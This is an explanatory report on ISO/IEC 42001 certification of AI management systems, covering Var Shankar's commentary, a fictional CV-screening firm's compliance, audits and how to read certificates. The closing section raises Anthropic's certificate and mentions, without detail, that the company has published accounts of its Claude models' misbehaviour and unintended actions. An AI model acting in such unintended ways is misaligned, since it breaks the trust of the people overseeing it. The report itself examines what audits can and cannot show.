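# Var Shankar on ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI management systems

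## Var Shankar's work on AI standards and certification

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for how an organization manages the artificial intelligence (AI) it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Independent auditors can certify organizations that meet the requirements.

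ISO/IEC 42001 is what lawyers call "soft law", meaning rules that no court enforces directly but that organizations follow anyway, for commercial reasons or because a regulator takes notice of them. Var Shankar, a lawyer who has spent most of the 2020s on AI governance, writes about the standard because companies and regulators may use it to work out what a law means in practice. In *Putting AI Standards into Action*, a blog post for business leaders, Shankar and Steve Mills, the chief AI ethics officer of the consulting firm BCG, note that regulators often look to standards when they judge whether a company complies. Their main example is the European Union's AI Act, which leaves European standards bodies to spell out what its requirements for risk management, data quality or human oversight mean.

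### Standards, certificates and accreditation

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements. If a bakery sells cream cakes to a supermarket, a standard for the cakes might set the highest temperature at which anyone may store them. A management system standard sets requirements for how the bakery runs itself. The bakery has to make someone responsible for food safety, work out where contamination could get in, keep temperature records, and find out why any batch spoils.

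Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process, system or organization meets stated requirements. If a supermarket has a list of requirements for a bakery, the baker can check the bakery against the list, or the supermarket can send its own inspector. In certification, an independent certification body audits the bakery and states in writing that the bakery meets the requirements. In accreditation, a national accreditation body examines the certification body and formally recognizes it as competent to certify, so that the supermarket has a reason to trust the auditors.

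ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organization directs and checks its development or use of AI. The certification body BSI says in its *ISO/IEC 42001* that it was the first body that UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, accredited to certify organizations against the standard. BSI audits a company, and a company that passes can show the certificate to its customers.

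ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organization's AI management system, not any particular AI system. Schellman, a firm that provides ISO services, wrote in a March 2026 article for the Cloud Security Alliance that the standard does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches. Someone who wants assurance about one AI system in one use, such as a bank's automated lending decisions, needs a separate system-level certification. Much of what Shankar has said about "certification" concerns this system-level kind, though it is easily mistaken for comment on ISO/IEC 42001.

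*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, distinguishes two motives for seeking certification. In food safety, aerospace and medical devices, regulation imposes hard requirements, and companies need a way to demonstrate that they comply. Elsewhere, companies seek certificates voluntarily to stand out from competitors. The motive for ISO/IEC 42001 certification was at first commercial, and much of the interest in it comes from the possibility that companies will also want it to demonstrate compliance with regulation.

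### Career and interests

Shankar studied law at Harvard and practised in the capital markets and banking divisions of Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York. He then worked for the government of British Columbia, in a unit that designed digital public services, where he dealt with questions of privacy, security and fast procurement during the COVID-19 response. In 2021 he and Alexis Cook of Google published an AI ethics course on Kaggle, an online community for data scientists. In Armilla AI's podcast interview *Decoding AI Ethics and Governance with Var Shankar* (2024), he says he was struck that the methods in research on machine learning fairness needed a lot of data, which companies often did not have and which the law might not allow them to use in that way.

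Shankar then joined the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit with corporate members, where he led the policy, delivery and customer success team from March 2022. On 12 October 2023 the Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced his appointment as executive director to succeed Ashley Casovan. He seems to have become involved somewhat before March 2022, since the Responsible AI Institute (2024) thanked him when he left for nearly three years with the team. On 14 May 2024 Enzai (2024), a Belfast company that makes AI governance software, announced that it had hired Shankar as chief AI and privacy officer to build up its New York office.

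The OECD's *Var Shankar* profile names him as founder of the Council on AI Governance. The World Economic Forum's *Var Shankar* profile lists him as the council's chair and as a lecturer at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL). Neither profile is dated, but an events listing, GRC World Forums' *Chief AI and Privacy Officer, Enzai*, still listed him at Enzai for a talk on 11 December 2024, so he probably changed roles after that.

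At both the Institute and Enzai, Shankar had a professional interest in the spread of AI standards and certification. The Institute was building a certification programme when it appointed him. The programme certified AI systems rather than organizations, so it did not compete directly with ISO/IEC 42001. The Institute had also mapped its assessments to the standard, so more demand for the standard could mean more demand for the assessments. Enzai sells software for complying with AI laws and standards, as Shankar said in the hiring announcement. The company now has a product page, *ISO 42001 certification, clause by clause*, for customers preparing for an audit. The page is unsigned and is evidence of Enzai's business, not of Shankar's opinions.

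His co-authors and interviewers also had a stake in the subject. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the host of the Armilla podcast, said on air that Armilla had been the Institute's partner for three years. BCG, where Mills works, was a member of the Institute, and BCG (2026) later announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These interests don't make Shankar's claims wrong. Readers can easily check his descriptions of the standard against its text, but his predictions about its usefulness would be more convincing with evidence from people with less at stake.

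### The public record

Shankar has written and spoken far more about AI standards and certification in general than about ISO/IEC 42001. The known items, in rough order of date:

- 2022: a paper on AI certification.
- 2023: Schwartz, Casovan and Shankar, in *Understanding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management*, explain the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. ISO 42001 appears in a table of example standards.
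- 2023 or earlier: a podcast, Access Partnership's *Unlocking the Future of AI with Var Shankar*, on whether it is too early to regulate AI, with some discussion of certification programmes and soft law.
- Undated: "This underestimated tool could make AI innovation safer", an article on certification for the World Economic Forum, whose author page gives Shankar's title as director of policy, the post he held before October 2023.
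- Late 2023: a press release from the Responsible AI Institute on a set of benchmarks for company AI policies, vendors and language models. The Institute names ISO 42001, then still unfinished. Shankar's quotation mentions only "evolving global standards".
- 30 January 2024: Shankar and Dawson (2024), in *AI Standards and Certification Programmes in a Competitive Global Landscape*, answer critics who object to such programmes on democratic grounds.
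- 2024: a report on AI certification by the Certification Working Group (2024), which lists Shankar among some twenty contributors.
- Between December 2023 and May 2024: the post by Shankar and Mills on what AI standards are for and how a company can start using them.
- Between October 2023 and May 2024: a short panel answer, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Var Shankar*, on whether companies are doing enough to manage AI risk. He thought most were not.
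- 12 April 2024: the Armilla podcast.
- 10 May 2024: Shankar (2024), in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, proposes the international body against money laundering as a model for cooperation on advanced AI.
- May to December 2024: three talks for GRC World Forums, on working alongside machines, on AI regulation in the United States, and on the geopolitics of the second Trump presidency.

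Shankar may well have done more work on AI standards and certification. The OECD lists him as a contributor to its AI blog, and Tech Policy Press has a contributor page for him, *Var Shankar*, but neither lists an article. The AI Summit New York's page, also titled *Var Shankar*, lists him as a speaker for the Council on AI Governance but gives no topic.

Shankar goes beyond naming ISO/IEC 42001 in only three of these items: the post with Mills, the Armilla podcast and one sentence in the article on money laundering. All three date from his time at the Institute, within about five months of the standard's publication and well over a year before BCG's certificate. He has no known signed articles or recorded talks on the standard from his time at Enzai, the Council or Purdue.

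### What Shankar says about ISO/IEC 42001

Shankar brings up the standard in the podcast when Ramakrishnan asks how law and AI will develop together. He sees two models of governance emerging, the EU's AI Act and a looser American approach led by federal agencies, states and cities. He is also "really bullish" on two instruments. One is a G7 code of conduct for organizations working with the most advanced AI systems. The other is ISO/IEC 42001, which he calls "even more global" because many countries outside the G7, including China, take part in ISO.

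Shankar expects instruments like these to be "the glue" between company practice and the various national rules. He seems to mean that a company builds its processes and reporting around a common standard, then uses them to comply with Europe's AI Act and whatever the United States, Canada and Britain require. He adds that shared terms and concepts would help everyone respond quickly to new developments.

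This is plausible, but Shankar was making a forecast four months after publication, and he gave no example of a company that had done it or a regulator that had accepted the result. The saving depends on governments recognizing the same records as evidence, which they are free not to do. He briefly acknowledged that a standard with such wide membership brings "its own set of challenges" for companies that operate in different political and cultural settings.

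On that point he refers listeners to something he had recently written with Phil Dawson of Armilla about ISO/IEC 42001 in a global context. This must be the January 2024 article, which has a section on China's role in standard-setting. The article never mentions ISO/IEC 42001, probably because Shankar and Dawson wrote it before the standard came out. They refer to AI standards still "underway" at ISO and treat 2023 as the current year. Although Shankar describes the article as being about ISO/IEC 42001, its arguments concern AI standards and certification programmes as a whole.

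Later in the interview, Shankar sorts the rules for AI into three layers. Existing laws are the baseline, since there is "no carve out for AI", and new laws such as the AI Act add to them. The third layer is soft law, in which he includes ISO/IEC 42001, the G7 code and the Institute's own certification programme.

He then explains the Institute's own certification procedure. A company can use the Institute's assessment of an AI system internally and file the result. It may also bring in a third party, other than the Institute, to check how it applied the assessment and dealt with the risks. It might do this if the system will have very many users, or if the system is an early product and the company wants to reassure investors, government or consumers. This procedure certifies an individual AI system, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would examine the organization's management system. He does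 not describe such an audit in this part of the interview.

Ramakrishnan is not sure that companies can cope with another instrument. A firm of more than 2,000 people, he says, already has to deal with ISO/IEC 42001, local and national regulations and its own internal policies, perhaps seven or eight sets of rules in all. Shankar advises such firms to begin with their two or three largest uses of AI and put lasting measures in place: governance, independent internal review, staff training, good data, and checks at each stage of a system's life. He also warns that companies often do not know where their AI risk comes from. It can enter through an AI product they buy, employees who use public AI tools on their own, older software whose vendor adds an AI feature, or systems they build themselves. He wants the people who assess AI at each of these points to meet and agree to apply the same standard.

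This is sensible advice for any company, with or without the standard, but it doesn't quite answer Ramakrishnan. If ISO/IEC 42001 is glue, then adopting it should reduce the number of moving parts, and Shankar could have said which of the seven or eight it would replace or absorb. He showed that he knew the problem well in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* panel, where he urged companies to align with AI risk standards "without getting lost in overlapping requirements and controls".

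Shankar's fullest treatment of the standard is his post with Mills, which they signed jointly, so no sentence in it can safely be attributed to him alone. They define a management system as a way for an organization to achieve its objectives on some topic. They compare ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, the well-known information security standard, which helps an organization handle existing and emerging security risks as a whole. ISO/IEC 42001, they write, does the equivalent for AI in organizations of all sizes, and covers objectives, policies, governance, resources, leadership and monitoring. They introduce it as a standard that "provides guidance", which slightly understates its role, because it also sets the requirements that auditors certify against. Shankar and Mills later mention these requirements and say that an organization can undergo an audit and obtain a certificate.

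Shankar mentions the standard only once in the money-laundering article, where he counts it among the "foundational elements of global responsible AI efforts", along with the OECD's AI principles and the G7's principles and code of conduct. He does not argue for this. But in the same article, he complains that the G7 process is not yet truly global because countries such as China are outside it. A month earlier, on the podcast, he had given China's presence as one reason for favoring ISO/IEC 42001.

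## Setting up an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 fill about a dozen pages, in clauses 4 to 10, followed by four annexes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text in full. European standards bodies adopted the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), without modification in March 2026, so the 2023 wording was still current then. An organization may take the clauses in any order, but most use results from earlier ones, so it makes sense to start at clause 4.

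Suppose that Larkfield, a firm of 200 people, sells CV-screening software to employers. The software scores the applicants for a job, and a recruiter at the employer decides whom to interview. Larkfield trained the scoring model on past hiring decisions, and it buys a language model from a supplier to pick out skills and job titles from each CV. The firm already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security. (Larkfield is fictional, as are all its figures.)

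### Context, leadership and policy (clauses 4 and 5)

Larkfield starts by considering what its AI systems are for and what role it plays in each. It develops and provides the CV-screening product, and it is a customer of the company whose chatbot its support staff use. These roles affect which of the later requirements and controls apply. The firm also has to consider outside pressures, such as the law on automated hiring, and internal ones, such as its contracts, and decide whether climate change is relevant.

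Larkfield then identifies its "interested parties", which include anyone its decisions can affect. Employers and regulators are among them, and so are job applicants, who have no contract with Larkfield and may never have heard of it. Larkfield decides which of these parties' requirements its AI management system will address, and writes down the system's scope. The scope could be the whole company or only the unit that makes the CV-screening product. The narrower scope would save work but could leave out the support chatbot.

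Clause 5 requires top management, in this case Larkfield's directors, to provide resources, adopt an AI policy, and make someone responsible for keeping the system in line with the standard and reporting to them on its performance. The policy must suit the company's purpose, give a framework for setting objectives, and commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. A vague policy could probably meet these requirements. The guidance in Annex B is more useful because it recommends adding principles for all AI work and a process for exceptions. Larkfield might write that no customer may reject an applicant on the score alone, and that only the chief product officer can allow an exception.

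### One risk, from identification to record (clause 6)

Most of Larkfield's new work is in clause 6. The firm needs a process for AI system impact assessment, a documented study of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. The assessment covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Larkfield then considers the results in its AI risk assessment, which also covers consequences for the company. If the software wrongly marks down a good applicant, that is an impact on the applicant even if Larkfield loses no customers over it.

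Annex B recommends considering whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, and software that helps decide who gets an interview plainly does. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detailed guidance. Its topics, as listed in NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, include who is responsible for an assessment, who approves it and how to monitor it afterwards. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, Henry Davies, a data protection officer, expects organizations to benefit from merging these assessments with the privacy assessments they already do. Merging them would suit Larkfield as long as the combined form covers more than privacy, since an applicant can get an unfair score from data that the firm holds lawfully.

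During the impact assessment, Larkfield's team realizes that the model may have learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with gaps in their employment, many of whom were ill, raising children or caring for relatives. Under the risk criteria Larkfield has already set, as clause 6 requires, a difference irrelevant to the job may lower an applicant's score in at most 5% of test cases. Testers write 500 pairs of CVs, identical except that one CV in each pair has a two-year gap. The CV with the gap gets a lower score in 140 pairs, or 28%. Larkfield rates the consequences as serious and the likelihood as high, and decides to treat this risk first.

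The firm could withdraw the product or warn employers about the problem. It decides instead to retrain the model without information about gaps, and then works out what controls it needs. A control is a measure that an organization adopts to treat a risk. Larkfield's main control is to repeat the gap test before every release and release nothing that fails. It must also compare its controls with the list in Annex A to check whether it has missed a necessary one. Larkfield finds that it has no way for applicants to report harm (control A.8.3), so it adds a web form.

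After the retraining, the gap lowers the score in 15 pairs, or 3%. The responsible managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Larkfield now has the whole history on file. The impact assessment describes the applicants at risk, the risk register holds the test results and the 5% criterion, and the treatment plan lists a deadline and the engineer in charge.

Larkfield chose the 5% limit itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks but sets no limit on bias or error. A competitor could choose 20%, go through the same steps and keep equally good records, although discrimination law might stop it. Davies calls the standard "light on detail". He thinks this will suit organizations that are already developing their own frameworks better than those that want a complete template.

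### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine groups:

| Group in Annex A | Controls | An example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organization | 2 | Give engineers a way to report concerns about the model |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computers and people behind the product |
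| A.5 Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess the effects on applicants and on society |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Test before release, monitor in use, keep event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Set quality requirements for past hiring records and note their origin |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Explain the scores to recruiters and take reports of harm |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Make sure staff use the chatbot only as intended |
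| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Agree with the language model's supplier who is responsible for what |

An organization doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own. It lists the controls it needs in a document called the statement of applicability, which also gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It might exclude a control because the risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no law or other outside requirement calls for it. It can also exclude a control for one system only. Larkfield didn't build the chatbot, so it can leave out the control on documenting design and development (A.6.2.3) for the chatbot and keep it for the CV-screening product.

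The freedom to exclude controls is limited. As Davies points out, any organization that wants a certificate must meet the requirements in the clauses, and several controls repeat those requirements. If Larkfield excluded A.5.5, on impacts on society, clause 6 would still require it to assess them. An exclusion makes more difference where the duty appears mainly in Annex A, as with data quality (A.7.4) or information for users (A.8.2). But those controls are among the hardest for a company that scores job applicants to justify excluding.

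Annex B gives advice on implementing each control. It takes up 25 pages of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, compared with four for Annex A. Under data quality, for instance, it recommends considering how bias affects the system's fairness and adjusting the model or data accordingly. Larkfield must consider this advice when it chooses its controls, but doesn't have to justify departing from it. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, such as fairness and robustness, and seven sources of risk, such as poor training data. Annex D discusses how to combine the standard with others.

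### Running and checking the system (clauses 7 to 10)

Clause 7, on support, requires Larkfield to have enough resources, evidence that its people are competent, staff who know the AI policy, and controlled documents. Clause 8 requires it to carry out its plans and to repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Larkfield must also control the outside products it relies on. If the supplier replaces the language model, Larkfield should run the gap test again, even though its own code hasn't changed.

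Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits, and regular reviews by top management. Suppose an internal auditor checks ten releases of the CV-screening software and finds one that went out without the gap test because a developer had classed it as a minor update. Under clause 10, Larkfield runs the missing test and traces the omission to a release checklist that exempts minor updates. It searches for similar cases and finds two more. It then removes the exemption, checks some months later that the change has worked, and keeps a record of these steps for the next management review.

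The best argument for a management system over a single test is that the 3% result was true of one version of the software and is weak evidence about the version employers are using a year later.

### What carries over from ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO's "harmonized structure", so it shares its clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions with ISO/IEC 27001 and other management system standards. Larkfield can keep its procedures for approving and storing documents, and add AI to its existing internal audits, management review and corrective action process. It also knows how to write a statement of applicability, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires one for security controls.

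Larkfield can't assume that its staff's skills will transfer as easily. An auditor who knows how to check access rights may not know whether 500 pairs of CVs are a good test of bias. Larkfield will have to train the auditor or find another.

Some of the work is new:

- **An inventory of AI systems.** None of the 38 controls requires one in so many words. But Larkfield can't consider the purpose of each system, as clause 4 requires, unless it knows what systems it has. Its security records probably list the chatbot as one more software subscription. They may well miss AI features that vendors have added to older software, a source of risk that Shankar warned about on the Armilla podcast.
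- **Impact on applicants.** A security risk assessment deals with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Larkfield could protect every CV perfectly and still score the applicants unfairly.
- **Data quality.** Past hiring records can be secure, complete and accurate, and still be bad training data because the employers made biased decisions.
- **Information for users.** The users are the recruiters, who need to know what the score means, how accurate it is and how to override it. No control expressly requires Larkfield to tell applicants that software scored them. Under A.8.5 it has to work out what it is obliged to report and to whom, so the answer depends largely on the law and on its contracts.

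### Comparison with the NIST AI RMF

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, in January 2023. It sets out desirable outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture, "map" covers understanding a system's context and possible effects, "measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. The framework is voluntary, and the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still listed it as non-binding in May 2026. Larkfield would not receive a certificate for following it, even in full.

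In the explainer that Shankar co-wrote in 2023, Schwartz and colleagues say that "govern" should run through the other three functions, and that people across an organization, not only developers, are responsible for AI risk. They predict wide adoption of the framework because organizations around the world already use NIST's voluntary frameworks for privacy and cybersecurity. They note that it gives no guidance for particular uses, sectors or sizes of organization, and they expect others to fill the gap with "profiles", perhaps including one for hiring. A good hiring profile would be more useful to Larkfield than the general text.

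The explainer also promotes the Responsible AI Institute's own certification programme, and recommends the AI RMF as preparation for product certification.

A company can use both documents with the help of a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one to the parts of another. NIST hosts a crosswalk between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It isn't NIST's own work, since NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page credits it to Microsoft and warns that a listing doesn't mean either document fully covers the other. Some of Larkfield's steps match up as follows:

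| Larkfield's step | AI RMF outcome | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| List its AI systems | Govern 1.6 | B.4.2 to B.4.6 |
| Describe the possible effects on applicants | Map 1.1 | 6.1.4, B.5.2 to B.5.5 |
| Test for bias against people with employment gaps | Measure 2.11 | B.5.4, B.5.5 |
| Choose and plan a response | Manage 1.3 | 6.1.1 to 6.1.4 |
| Monitor the product after release | Manage 4.1 | 9.2.1, B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 |

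Larkfield should treat these matches as starting points, because some are loose. The AI RMF calls for an inventory of AI systems, while sections B.4.2 to B.4.6 are mostly about the data, tools, computers and people behind each system. For bias, Microsoft points to the guidance on impact assessment but omits the guidance on testing (B.6.2.4), which contains much of the advice relevant to the gap test. The crosswalk also contains mistakes, such as labeling B.2.2, the section on AI policy, "Customers".

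The AI RMF goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 in places. It calls for a way for affected people to appeal a system's outcomes, while the nearest control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires only a way to report adverse impacts. The AI RMF also has an outcome on retiring AI systems safely. Microsoft matches this to the guidance on operation and monitoring, which doesn't discuss retirement. But ISO/IEC 42001 has firm requirements for internal audit and corrective action, and an outside auditor can check whether Larkfield meets them.

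The framework may change soon. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from it. In August 2026 the online edition of the framework (NIST, 2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The revision could affect Govern 3.1, which calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. It is less clear whether the revision will change the outcome on fairness and bias.

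Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that an order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the day after the order it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

### Does the shared structure reduce the overlap?

In his answer for MIT Sloan Management Review, Shankar called for long-term approaches, cultural change, better training and alignment with new standards. But he didn't name any standards or explain how companies could avoid being confused by the overlap.

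The harmonized structure helps more with overlapping requirements than with overlapping controls. Larkfield can run one management system for security and AI, with one audit programme and one management review. AI system impact assessment is the only major process in the clauses without a counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. But the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 controls, and Larkfield now has to consider another 38 for AI. A few of these overlap with the security controls, such as those on event logs and suppliers, but most require separate work.

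The structure that ISO management standards share doesn't help with documents from outside ISO. The AI RMF has a different structure, so companies need a crosswalk, and laws have their own structures too. Davies notes that the standard is neutral between jurisdictions. This suits a multinational that wants one framework for the whole group, but he warns that it can't replace compliance with local law.

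Daniel Schiff (2026) addresses the same problem in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. Schiff works at Purdue, where Shankar lectures, but he wrote the chapter alone and the views are his own. He classes ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF as standards for organizational processes, and warns that competing standards can leave organizations unable to decide which to follow. He suggests that they settle for a set of frameworks that is good enough for their capacity, and adopt it in layers. Larkfield could use ISO/IEC 42001 as its base and take from the AI RMF only what the base lacks, starting with a way for applicants to appeal.

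## Getting certified and reading a certificate

Larkfield now has a working AI management system, but its customers have no independent evidence of this. When a large employer asks for proof, Larkfield decides to seek certification.

### Choosing a certification body

In most countries, any firm may audit Larkfield and sell it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An accredited certification body, however, has shown a national accreditation body that it meets the standards for auditors. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1, covers the certification of all kinds of management systems. Another, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds requirements specific to AI and came out in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. India's accreditation board, NABCB, includes much of the text of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist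 it uses to vet certification bodies.

Many of the requirements concern independence. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit. So Larkfield can't pay one firm to write its impact assessments and then certify them.

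The competence requirements are more modest. Each auditor needs four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least a year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems. The team as a whole must understand impact assessment, data quality and bias. During a transition period that can run to the end of 2027, a team leader can have experience of three ISO/IEC 27001 audits instead of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise required. A year of AI-related work doesn't make someone a good judge of software that scores job applicants, so Larkfield should ask whether anyone on the team has worked with language models or hiring software.

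An unaccredited firm could do a better audit than an accredited one, but the employer would have no easy way to know, because no accreditation body has checked the firm's independence or its auditors. The employer would have to investigate the firm, which is the work the certificate was supposed to save. Larkfield should also check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because the firm that certified its information security may be accredited only for ISO/IEC 27001.

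### The audit

The length of the audit depends largely on how many people do work that affects the AI management system. Larkfield counts 40, after converting the hours of part-timers and contractors into full-time jobs. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of audit times, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. For a client with 26 to 45 people doing such work, the table lists 6 auditor days if the client only uses AI systems, 8.5 if it is responsible for their whole life cycle, and 11.5 if it has several roles. Larkfield makes one system and uses another, so it needs 11.5 days, or about six days each for two auditors. In that time, they can read the main documents, interview some of the staff and follow a few decisions through the records. They can't rebuild the scoring model or test it thoroughly, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require them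 to.

In stage 1, the auditors review Larkfield's documents and judge whether it is ready for the rest of the audit. Larkfield has to tell them in advance if it wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If they can't do the audit without that material, it can't go ahead until Larkfield gives them access. The auditors notice that the statement of applicability covers the support chatbot but Larkfield has never assessed the chatbot's impact. They warn that this could count as a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. Larkfield carries out the assessment before they come back.

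In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records, partly to find out whether Larkfield follows its own policies, such as the ban on rejecting applicants on the score alone. An auditor asks an engineer to show her the settings customers can change, and finds one that automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 40. Two employers have switched it on, and the chief product officer, who has to approve any exception, has never heard of it. The auditors also find that three employees have no training records.

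ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The auditors class the automatic rejections as major and the missing training records as minor. They must describe their evidence but may not suggest a cause or a remedy. Larkfield removes the setting and finds that its developers had added it at a customer's request without checking the policy. It adds a policy check to the approval of new features.

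Before it grants a certificate, the certification body must verify that any major nonconformity has been corrected. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept Larkfield's plan for correcting it. Larkfield can therefore receive its certificate while the three training records are still missing, and the certificate won't mention them. Someone other than the auditors makes the final decision on certification.

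The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years, and audits the whole system again before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit can cover only part of the system, but it must include internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes, and action on earlier nonconformities. Between visits, Larkfield must report anything that could affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners and major changes to processes, but not a retrained model, so Larkfield's product could probably change a lot between audits without the auditors hearing about it.

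The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if Larkfield persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, and withdraw it or narrow its scope if Larkfield doesn't fix the problems in time.

### Reading a certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells software for automating business tasks, has put its certificate online. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) takes up two pages, and most of what a buyer needs is on them:

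| Item | Automation Anywhere's certificate | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI-based automation products and services, hosted in cloud accounts that the company manages | Does it include the product I'm buying, in the form I'll use it? |
| Role | AI provider and AI user | Is this what the company does for me? |
| Sites | Headquarters in San Jose | Do the people who build and run the product work there? |
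| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Which controls does it exclude, and why? |
| Dates | 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | Is the certificate still valid today? |
| Certification body | A-LIGN | Who accredited it, and for which standard? |

The scope is broad, but it refers to products hosted in cloud accounts that Automation Anywhere manages, so a customer that wants to run the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate still applies. It is also slightly puzzling that the certificate lists the company as a provider and user of AI but not as a producer, since the scope includes "custom homegrown models". There may be a good explanation, and a buyer who cares about those models should ask for it.

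A certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability but doesn't reproduce it. The buyer has to ask the company for a copy, and the company may refuse. The buyer can more easily find out whether a certificate is genuine and still in force. According to NABCB's checklist, an accredited certification body must confirm a certificate's status and scope to people who ask, though a client can have some details withheld in exceptional cases, such as for security.

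A narrow scope can mislead a buyer even if everything on the certificate is true. Suppose one of Larkfield's competitors certifies only its use of a support chatbot, then puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the web page for its own CV-screening software. An employer could easily assume that auditors had looked at how the competitor builds that software. The certification rules forbid companies to imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, and the certification body must act against misleading claims, but it has to notice them first. An employer who asks for the certificate and reads the scope will see that it covers only the use of the chatbot.

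Companies also tend to describe certification as if it were an approval of their products. It was fair for IBM to announce that its audit took less than three months and found no nonconformities, but it also wrote that the certification "validates that IBM Granite aligns with internationally recognized best practices". Granite is IBM's family of AI models, so a reader could think the auditors had approved the models. Certification bodies aren't allowed to let clients give that impression, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it doesn't authorize the labeling of products. Automation Anywhere's certificate goes further and says that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

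### What the audit is evidence of

Larkfield's certificate is good evidence that it had a working AI management system at the time of the audit. It is more useful to the employer than Larkfield's own assurances because independent auditors looked for gaps between Larkfield's rules and its practice, found an important one and made sure that Larkfield closed it.

But the auditors saw only a sample. Suppose Larkfield had released 60 versions of its software in the past year, and its internal auditor had never caught the three that went out without the gap test. If the certification auditors picked six releases at random, they would have about a 72% chance of missing all three (54/60 × 53/59 × 52/58). Good auditors don't rely only on random picks, and they might have spotted the faulty release checklist. Even so, the rules require them to tell the client that their evidence comes from a sample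 and is therefore uncertain.

The certificate is much weaker evidence about the software itself. The auditors can confirm that Larkfield set a limit of 5% on the gap test, ran the test and got 3%. They don't confirm that 5% is low enough, that the test CVs resemble real ones, or that the software treats older applicants fairly, which the gap test doesn't measure. But they must check that Larkfield has identified the controls it needs, given its risk assessment, so they could object if it had ignored age altogether. How thoroughly they check this will depend on what they know about hiring software.

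The audit team must know the legal obligations that apply to AI and judge whether Larkfield's management system enables the company to meet them. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit". The auditors might check that Larkfield keeps a list of hiring laws and has someone responsible for following them, but they don't decide whether its software breaks any of those laws.

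### Anthropic's certificate and Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a useful test of these limits because it holds a certificate and has published detailed accounts of its models' misbehavior. It announced its certification in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The certification body was Schellman, which the US accreditation body ANAB had accredited. ISO/IEC 42006 came out six months after the announcement, so Schellman presumably followed the general rules for auditors and whatever ANAB had added for AI.

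Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as part of the framework. Neither the announcement nor Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the certificate's scope. The announcement refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate itself.

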